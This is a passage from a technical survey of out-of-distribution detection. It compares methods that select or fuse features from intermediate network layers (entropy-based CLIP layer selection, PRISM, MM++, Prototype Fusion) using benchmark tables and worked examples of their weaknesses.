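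Supervised features aren't necessarily better than self-supervised ones for finding unusual images, even when they were pretrained on more data. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) compared DINOv2, which is self-supervised, with supervised ViTs on two datasets of industrial defects, using the same image size and no extra processing. DINOv2's AUROC was at least four points higher on both. The networks also differ in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-supervision.

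There is less evidence on depth alone. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) trained ResNets with 10 to 152 layers while keeping the filter width fixed. Detection largely improved along with classification accuracy, and there was no sign that greater depth harmed detection. The experiment did not vary which layer supplied the features, so an earlier layer could still have worked better in the deeper networks.

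*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) comes closer to separating the two. It measured AUROC at each layer of VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, all trained on small pictures of clothing. The VGG networks share one design but vary in depth. In every network, AUROC rose gradually and then fell in the deep layers, as a harmful tunnel would cause it to do. But the pictures are simple, and no comparable series seems to exist for modern transformers or large photographs.

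### Text encoders

Text encoders show a similar benefit from using more than the last layer. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text transformer, on classification tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then computed the Mahalanobis score from four different sentence vectors and averaged the results over four ID datasets.

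| Tokens used | Layers used | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | Last | 96.74% | 17.42% |
| Average of all tokens | Last | 97.04% | 14.82% |
| Class token | Average of all layers | 97.38% | 13.26% |
| Average of all tokens | Average of all layers | 99.25% | 3.12% |

Each change helped modestly on its own, and the two together helped far more. The detector averages the layers' vectors before computing a single score, so this is feature fusion. Fitting the detector to the averaged vector also avoids the mismatched head.

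Most of the gain was on OOD texts that differed from the ID data in style and source. With short film reviews as ID data, AUROC on longer reviews from another collection rose from 69.9% to 97.6%. When the OOD texts had new topics but the same background, AUROC rose by less than half a percentage point. Similarly, for images, earlier layers help most when the appearance changes.

More recent work on language models has focused on how useful each layer is for new tasks. *Layer by layer, module by module* cites a 2025 study in which Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers of large language models consistently outperformed the final ones. They attributed this to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next part of its input. *Layer by layer, module by module* disputes that explanation because a supervised ViT showed the same pattern on data unlike its pretraining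 data. Fine-tuning the ViT on each new dataset made its final layers the best. Neither study measured OOD detection, so the best layer for detecting unfamiliar text in current language models remains an open question.

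## Choosing or fusing layers without out-of-distribution examples

A developer who has only ID data can still use more than one layer. One option is to select a few layers by some property of their ID scores and average the scores of those layers. The other is feature fusion, which joins the features of several layers into one vector and fits a single detector to it. The best-documented methods of both kinds beat the last layer on average but do worse than it on some OOD datasets.

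### Selecting layers by the entropy of their scores

De la Jara and colleagues designed a selection rule for image-text models such as CLIP. It uses the MCM score, which compares an image with a short text for each ID class, and has four steps:

1. List every set of up to five layers that includes the last one. A network with 12 layers has 562 such sets.
2. For each set $C$, give every ID image the average of its MCM scores at the layers in $C$.
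3. Sort these averages into a histogram with $B$ bins. If $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$, compute the entropy
$$H(C)=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\ln p_b.$$
4. Use the set with the lowest entropy for all future images.

The entropy is 0 if all the scores fall into one bin and $\ln B$ if they spread evenly over all $B$ bins. The idea is that tightly clustered ID scores leave more room for OOD scores to fall outside the cluster. The rule needs ID images and class names but no labels, and the search took about 50 seconds on one graphics card.

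The table gives the FPR95 of two CLIP transformers with ImageNet-1K as ID data.

| OOD data | ViT-B/16, last layer | ViT-B/16, selected layers | ViT-B/32, last layer | ViT-B/32, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.67% | 15.98% | 33.85% | 12.02% |
| SUN, scenes | 37.41% | 45.58% | 40.99% | 28.98% |
| Places, scenes | 43.67% | 35.71% | 46.71% | 35.69% |
| Textures | 57.34% | 25.51% | 60.90% | 39.36% |
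| Average | 42.27% | 30.70% | 45.61% | 29.01% |

In ViT-B/16, the selected layers wrongly accepted far fewer textures as in-distribution (ID) than the last layer alone, but more images from SUN, one of the two scene datasets. The selection rule can't predict such a loss because it uses only ID scores. Textures benefited most, which doesn't fit De la Jara and colleagues' suggestion that scenes benefit most because early layers preserve layout.

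The rule also helped with near-OOD data, raising the average AUROC on NINCO and SSB-Hard from 68.12% to 75.71%. When Pascal-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, was the ID data, the average FPR95 fell from 40.20% to 26.97% in ViT-B/16 but only from 44.80% to 43.77% in ViT-B/32. In ViT-B/32, however, the FPR95 on Places rose from 37.70% to 49.17%.

### How much the entropy rule contributes

Averaging several layers may matter more than choosing them by entropy. When De la Jara and colleagues compared ways of choosing up to five layers, random selection performed about as well as the entropy rule on average. They argue that the rule is still better because random choices vary widely, but they left that variation out of their figure. If they are right, the rule mainly helps by avoiding unlucky choices.

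Some direct evidence supports the rule. Across the candidate sets of both ViT-B networks, lower entropy went with lower FPR95, and the relationship was stronger for sets with fewer layers.

De la Jara and colleagues also argue that no fixed set of layers suits every ID dataset. Using OOD data, they found the 50 best sets for ImageNet-1K and the 50 best for Pascal-VOC, and only four sets appeared in both lists. Those four had an average FPR95 of 30.0% over the two benchmarks, close to the 28.8% for sets chosen by entropy separately for each dataset. The last layer alone averaged about 41%. These results show that a fixed choice can work well on both datasets, although a developer couldn't have identified the four sets without OOD data.

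### How the histogram can mislead

Low entropy doesn't always mean good separation. Suppose eight ID images have scores of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and so on to 15/16, and the histogram has eight equal bins between 0 and 1. Each bin holds one image, so the entropy is $\ln 8$, or about 2.08.

If we add a layer that gives every image, ID or OOD, a score of 0.5, averaging moves all the scores halfway towards 0.5. The eight images then occupy only the middle four bins, with two in each, and the entropy falls to $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The rule therefore ranks the new set above the old one, even though the added layer carries no information. AUROC and FPR95 are unchanged because the order of the images is the same.

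Whether this can happen depends on where the bins start and end, which De la Jara and colleagues don't specify. The bins can't run from 0 to 1 in the ImageNet experiments, because every set of layers would then have an entropy of zero and the rule couldn't choose between them. With 1,000 classes and a temperature of 1, every MCM score lies between 0.1% and about 0.73%, so all the scores would fall into the first bin, which would be 0.78% wide even with 128 bins.

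The bins must therefore cover a narrower range. A constant layer can still lower the entropy if the range is the same for every set. If the range instead runs from each set's lowest score to its highest, the constant layer has no effect, because the bins shrink along with the scores.

If the bins instead adapt to the scores, one unusual image can decide which layers the rule selects. Suppose 999 of 1,000 ID images have scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.3, and the last one scores 1. Eight bins from 0.2 to 1 are each 0.1 wide, so the first bin holds 999 images and the entropy is about 0.008. Without the outlier, the bins would cover only 0.2 to 0.3, and the entropy would be about 2.08.

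De la Jara and colleagues report stable results for 16 to 128 bins and worse results outside that range. However, their ImageNet experiments used 50,000 ID images, and a histogram is less reliable when a developer has only a few hundred.

### Averaging over several histograms

Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, tested the rule on medical images. On brain scans, with fewer than 1,000 ID images, changing the number of bins lowered AUROC by as much as 19.3%. Their version computes the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and selects the layers with the lowest average, using at most four layers.

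They compared it with the last layer and with a single 16-bin histogram, using two medical image-text models, UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP. The table gives the AUROC.

| ID data and network | OOD data | Last layer | One histogram | Five histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG, UniMedCLIP | Near | 50.5% | 29.1% | 54.6% |
| MIDOG, UniMedCLIP | Far | 84.3% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| MIDOG, BioMedCLIP | Near | 52.7% | 32.1% | 36.4% |
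| MIDOG, BioMedCLIP | Far | 46.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| OASIS-3, UniMedCLIP | Near | 55.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OASIS-3, UniMedCLIP | Far | 8.6% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| OASIS-3, BioMedCLIP | Near | 90.4% | 50.0% | 97.3% |
| OASIS-3, BioMedCLIP | Far | 49.0% | 60.7% | 100.0% |

Using five histograms helped most on the OASIS-3 brain scans. The ID images there were MRI scans and the near-OOD images were CT scans, which look very different.

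No method was useful for near-OOD tissue slides. The new rule's best AUROC was 54.6%, with an FPR95 of 94.4%, about the same as for an uninformative score. With BioMedCLIP, the selected layers were worse than chance because they rated OOD slides as more typical than ID slides. The last layer was slightly better than chance.

Using several histograms makes the result less dependent on the number of bins, but it doesn't solve the problem of the constant layer. If many ID scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging them with a constant score of 0.5 halves their spread. With fixed bins, this lowers the entropy by $\ln 2$ at all five bin counts, so the average entropy also falls by $\ln 2$.

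### Why joining features can detect more

Both versions of the entropy rule average scores that the detector computes separately at each layer. Feature fusion can also detect inputs whose features look normal at each layer but are unusual in combination.

In the earlier example, the input was high on one of two strongly correlated features and low on the other. If the features come from different layers, adding the layers' separate distances gives only 4.5, while a Mahalanobis score on the joined features gives 45 because it accounts for the fact that the two usually rise and fall together.

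The disadvantage is the size of the joined vector. The four stages of a ResNet-50 output 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 pooled features, or 3,840 in total. Their covariance matrix has about 7.4 million distinct entries, compared with 2.1 million for the penultimate layer alone.

### PRISM step by step

PRISM, a method by Krumpl and colleagues, reduces the joined vector to 512 dimensions before computing a distance. It needs labelled ID images but no OOD images.

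1. **Collect features.** Average-pool the output of each of the four stages of a ResNet, or average the patch tokens after every second block of a vision transformer.
2. **Scale and join.** Divide each layer's vector by its length, so that every layer contributes a vector of length 1. Then join these vectors into one long vector $z$.
3. **Find the main directions.** Compute the mean $\mu$ of the joined ID vectors and the 512 directions along which they vary most. This is principal component analysis (PCA), and the matrix $W$ holds the directions.
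4. **Split each new vector.** The coordinates along the main directions are $u=W^\top(z-\mu)$, and the part outside them is the residual $r=(z-\mu)-Wu$.
5. **Score.** Estimate the class means $\mu_c$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$ from the ID coordinates, then compute
$$S(x)=\Big[\min_c\,(u-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu_c)\Big]\times\lVert r\rVert^2.$$

A high value means an unusual image. The first factor is a Mahalanobis distance within the main directions. The second is the residual energy, which measures how much of the vector lies outside those directions.

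Because the factors are multiplied, their scales don't affect the ranking. If the residual energy were a thousand times larger for every image, all the scores would be multiplied by the same number and the ranking would stay the same. Adding the factors would require standardizing them first.

But the two factors can cancel. Suppose a typical ID image has a distance of 500 and a residual energy of 0.02, so its score is 10. An image with the same distance and three times the residual scores 30 and looks unusual. An image with a distance of 1,000 and a residual of 0.01 also scores 10, even though its distance is twice the typical value.

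PRISM can also lose information in compressed directions. Krumpl and colleagues regularize the covariance with a constant of 0.001. With the feature vectors from four layers each scaled to length 1, the variances of all directions add up to at most 4, so the 512 main directions have an average variance below 0.008. If the constant is added to every variance, it could far exceed the smallest of these and hide differences in those directions, much as it hid point A in the earlier example.

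### Results against a penultimate-layer score

Like PRISM, MDS++ scales features to length 1 and computes a Mahalanobis distance, but it uses only the penultimate layer. PRISM had an average AUROC of 93.92% over natural, medical and industrial images, while MDS++ was second among the 23 detectors with 89.13%.

Krumpl and colleagues also tested extreme-OOD data from unrelated fields, such as handwritten digits for a network trained on ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC of MDS++ before each arrow and that of PRISM after it. The last column is the average of the three groups, weighted equally.

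| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Extreme-OOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1% → 89.2% | 93.5% → 95.1% | 91.7% → 99.2% | 91.08% → 94.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.1% → 74.1% | 83.3% → 88.5% | 84.2% → 97.2% | 80.53% → 86.62% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 80.9% → 76.1% | 92.3% → 94.3% | 96.4% → 99.5% | 89.88% → 89.96% |
| MIDOG, tissue slides | 63.1% → 76.2% | 94.9% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.8% | 80.72% → 91.99% |
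| PhaKIR, surgical video | 56.5% → 85.4% | 66.6% → 92.5% | 92.0% → 100.0% | 71.69% → 92.60% |
| ICONIC-444, industrial | 90.5% → 91.5% | 97.9% → 98.2% | 100.0% → 100.0% | 96.12% → 96.56% |

Medical images account for about three quarters of the overall gain. On CIFAR-100, the gain comes entirely from far-OOD and extreme-OOD data. On near-OOD data, both methods score 74.1%, while the highest softmax probability, a much simpler score, reaches 80.3%.

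On ImageNet-1K, the averages are nearly equal despite a loss of almost five points on near-OOD data. Without the extreme-OOD group, MDS++ would lead 86.6% to 85.2%. Which method looks better therefore depends on how much weight a developer gives to images that hardly resemble the training data.

Some of PRISM's near-OOD errors on ImageNet are debatable. It accepted a hot air balloon from SSB-Hard as the ImageNet class "balloon", and it also accepted a picture labelled "black olives" that mainly shows a pizza. Such images can't explain why PRISM falls behind MDS++, because both methods scored the same images. A more likely reason is that features from earlier stages add variation that has little to do with new classes, as Yahiaoui and colleagues found when they added shallower layers to their detector.

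As with the layer ensemble, the large near-OOD gain on tissue slides may partly reflect differences in scanner or staining rather than new tumour types.

### Which part of PRISM helps

PRISM changes both the layers and the scoring rule, so its lead over MDS++ doesn't show how much the extra layers contribute. The paper's supplement has a more useful series of comparisons, averaged over the large benchmarks.

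| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MDS++ on the penultimate layer | 88.37% | 39.44% |
| MDS++ on each layer, scores averaged | 90.12% | 32.06% |
| Mahalanobis score on the joined features | 92.81% | 24.84% |
| PRISM with a standardized sum instead of a product | 93.24% | 24.21% |
| PRISM | 93.47% | 23.65% |
| PRISM without scaling each layer to length 1 | 87.87% | 36.82% |

Most of PRISM's improvement over averaging separate scores comes from joining the features, which raised AUROC by 2.7 points. The rest of the method, including its scoring rule, added 0.7 points. The gain from joining may be somewhat inflated if the separate scores weren't standardized.

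Scaling each layer is essential because PCA is sensitive to differences in scale between layers. The Mahalanobis distance alone would not be affected by a constant difference in scale. But with PCA, if one layer's features vary a hundred times as much as another's, they will take up most of the 512 directions.

Krumpl and colleagues also tested each factor of the score by itself, averaging over several network designs. The table gives the AUROC.

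| Score | ImageNet-1K | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance only | 89.94% | 91.42% | 95.21% | 92.19% |
| Residual energy only | 76.39% | 95.72% | 93.82% | 88.64% |
| Product of both | 89.88% | 94.86% | 95.67% | 93.47% |

The residual alone did better than the product on medical images but much worse on ImageNet-1K. A similar residual score that uses only the penultimate layer averaged 85.4% on the medical benchmarks and 84.1% on ImageNet-1K. Earlier layers therefore seem to help the residual score on medical images and hurt it on ImageNet-1K, although the two residual scores also differ in other details.

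The number of main directions matters little. The average AUROC stayed between 93.04% and 93.50% with 128, 256, 512 or 768 directions. The experiments did not vary which layers PRISM joins, so it's unclear whether leaving out the first stage would avoid the near-OOD loss on ImageNet.

PRISM's advantage also depends on the network. On industrial images, its AUROC with a compact transformer was 94.65%, compared with 86.12% for MDS++. On ImageNet-1K, it led by about two points with Swin-T but was slightly behind with ViT-B/16 (about 88.8% compared with 89.5%).

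### MM++: fusing only selected layers

*MM++* (Hossain, Islam Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) selects layers at which the features become more compressed, then fuses them by computing one Mahalanobis score on their joined features.

To measure compression, they scale the features to length 1 and compute the within-class covariance of each layer. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ are the variances along the layer's $D$ main directions. If $\bar\lambda_i$ is each eigenvalue's share of their sum, the entropy $H$, the entropy density $\rho$ and the drop $\Delta$ at layer $\ell$ are

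$$H_\ell=-\sum_i\bar\lambda_i\ln\bar\lambda_i,\qquad \rho_\ell=\frac{H_\ell}{D_\ell},\qquad \Delta_\ell=\rho_{\ell-1}-\rho_\ell.$$

The detector always includes the penultimate layer and adds the $K-1$ earlier layers with the largest positive drops. The entropy here measures how evenly a layer's features vary along different directions, whereas the entropy in the CLIP rule measures how widely the final scores spread.

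Hossain and colleagues divide the entropy by the number of features to make layers of different widths comparable, but this biases the resulting density toward lower values in wider layers. Suppose the features of a layer with 256 dimensions vary equally in all directions, and so do those of the next layer, which has 512. There is no compression, and the entropy rises from $\ln 256=5.55$ to $\ln 512=6.24$. But the density falls from 0.0217 to 0.0122, a drop of 0.0095.

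By comparison, if real compression between two layers of 512 features shrinks the variation from 512 directions to 64, the entropy falls from 6.24 to 4.16, but the density drops by only 0.0041. The rule would instead select the layer in the previous example, which only became wider. This can affect ResNets and other networks whose stages widen with depth, but not most vision transformers, whose width is constant. Dividing the entropy by $\ln D$ instead would give both uncompressed layers the same value.

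The rule also selects the layer after each drop. In the tunnel experiments, transfer accuracy was usually highest just before compression began. If compression discards information that a detector needs, the layer before the drop would be the better choice.

To stabilize the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the joined features, MM++ uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\gamma)\,\Sigma+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{D}\,I.$$

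Shrinkage mixes $\Sigma$ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. A formula sets $\gamma$ from the ID data, so the developer doesn't have to choose it. Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible even when there are more features than images, but it too can hide compressed directions. In the compressed layer of the two-point example, where the variances are 0.01 and 0.0001, a $\gamma$ of 0.01 lowers point A's score from 16 to about 10.7, which the detector still catches, but a $\gamma$ of 0.1 lowers it to about 2.7, which the detector misses.

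Hossain and colleagues report that MM++ works well with vision transformers, Swin and ConvNeXt, and that it beats other detectors when some ID classes have few training images. However, several of the datasets they call near-OOD, such as damaged ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-R, show familiar classes with a changed appearance, so good results on them don't show that MM++ can detect new classes.

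### Prototype Fusion: averaging similarities

*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) combines the scores from several layers rather than their features, so it is a layer ensemble despite its name. At each chosen layer, it scales the pooled features to length 1, averages them within each class and scales the averages again to get one prototype per class. A new image's score at a layer is its highest cosine similarity to any of that layer's prototypes. The final score is the unweighted average over the layers, and a low value suggests that the image is OOD.

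For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between $a$ and $b$ is $2-2\cos(a,b)$, so the prototype with the highest cosine similarity is also the nearest one. The method needs no covariance matrix, so it can work with few ID images, but it ignores how much the features normally vary in each direction.

This can make a heavily compressed layer almost irrelevant. In the two-point example, the compressed layer moves A to $(1,0.04)$, where its cosine similarity to the first class mean is about 0.9992. That is unusually low for this layer, because the second feature has a standard deviation of only 0.01. But if the cosine similarities of ID images at another layer vary by 0.05, a shortfall of 0.0008 has little effect on the average.

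On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Prototype Fusion had an average AUROC of 95.00% over five far-OOD datasets, against 92.66% for ESOOD, which trains a separate detector at each depth. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, Prototype Fusion beat the Mahalanobis score by 3.38 points. With RegNet, another convolutional network, it was 3.52 points behind ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before the network computes its output. Gul and colleagues mainly used far-OOD data, where intermediate layers usually help most.

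### What each method needs and assumes

| Method | What it combines | ID data needed | Choices left to the developer | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De la Jara and colleagues | Scores of selected layers | Unlabelled images and class names | Maximum number of layers, histogram bins | Concentrated ID scores mean good separation |
| Rai and colleagues | Scores of selected layers | Unlabelled images and class names | Maximum number of layers, several bin counts | The same, at several bin widths |
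| PRISM | Features of fixed layers | Labelled images | Layers, number of main directions | A few hundred directions describe ID features well |
| MM++ | Features of selected layers | Labelled images | Number of layers | Drops in entropy density mark useful layers |
| Prototype Fusion | Scores of fixed layers | A small labelled set | Layers and their weights | ID features point in a similar direction to their class mean |

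The entropy rules need the least data, but they have the mismatched-head problem because they apply CLIP's final projection to earlier layers. The other three methods avoid this problem by fitting new statistics to each layer or to the joined features.

The amount of ID data matters most for fusion. On MIDOG, even the penultimate layer has more features than there are training crops, and joining layers adds more features. PRISM avoids a singular covariance matrix by estimating covariance in only 512 directions, and MM++ avoids it by using shrinkage.

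None of the methods needs much extra memory or time at test time. Reading the intermediate layers of CLIP increased memory use by 3% to 12% on average, and PRISM added less than 1% to the running time of a ResNet-50 for batches of at least 16 images. PRISM also stores fewer numbers than a layer ensemble. For ImageNet-1K, it stores a mean of 512 numbers for each of the 1,000 classes, while separate Mahalanobis scores at the four stages would require 3,840 numbers per class.

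No published study seems to have compared all five methods on the same networks and data. The closest comparison between combining scores and joining features is in the PRISM supplement, where joining did better. That comparison didn't include selection by entropy, so it can't show whether well-chosen layers would close the gap.

These methods also depend indirectly on OOD data. A developer can fit either one without OOD examples, but the researchers chose the default settings based partly on their OOD test results. De la Jara and colleagues limited their sets to five layers after finding that three to six worked best on OOD data, and Krumpl and colleagues adopted the product partly because it gave the best OOD results.
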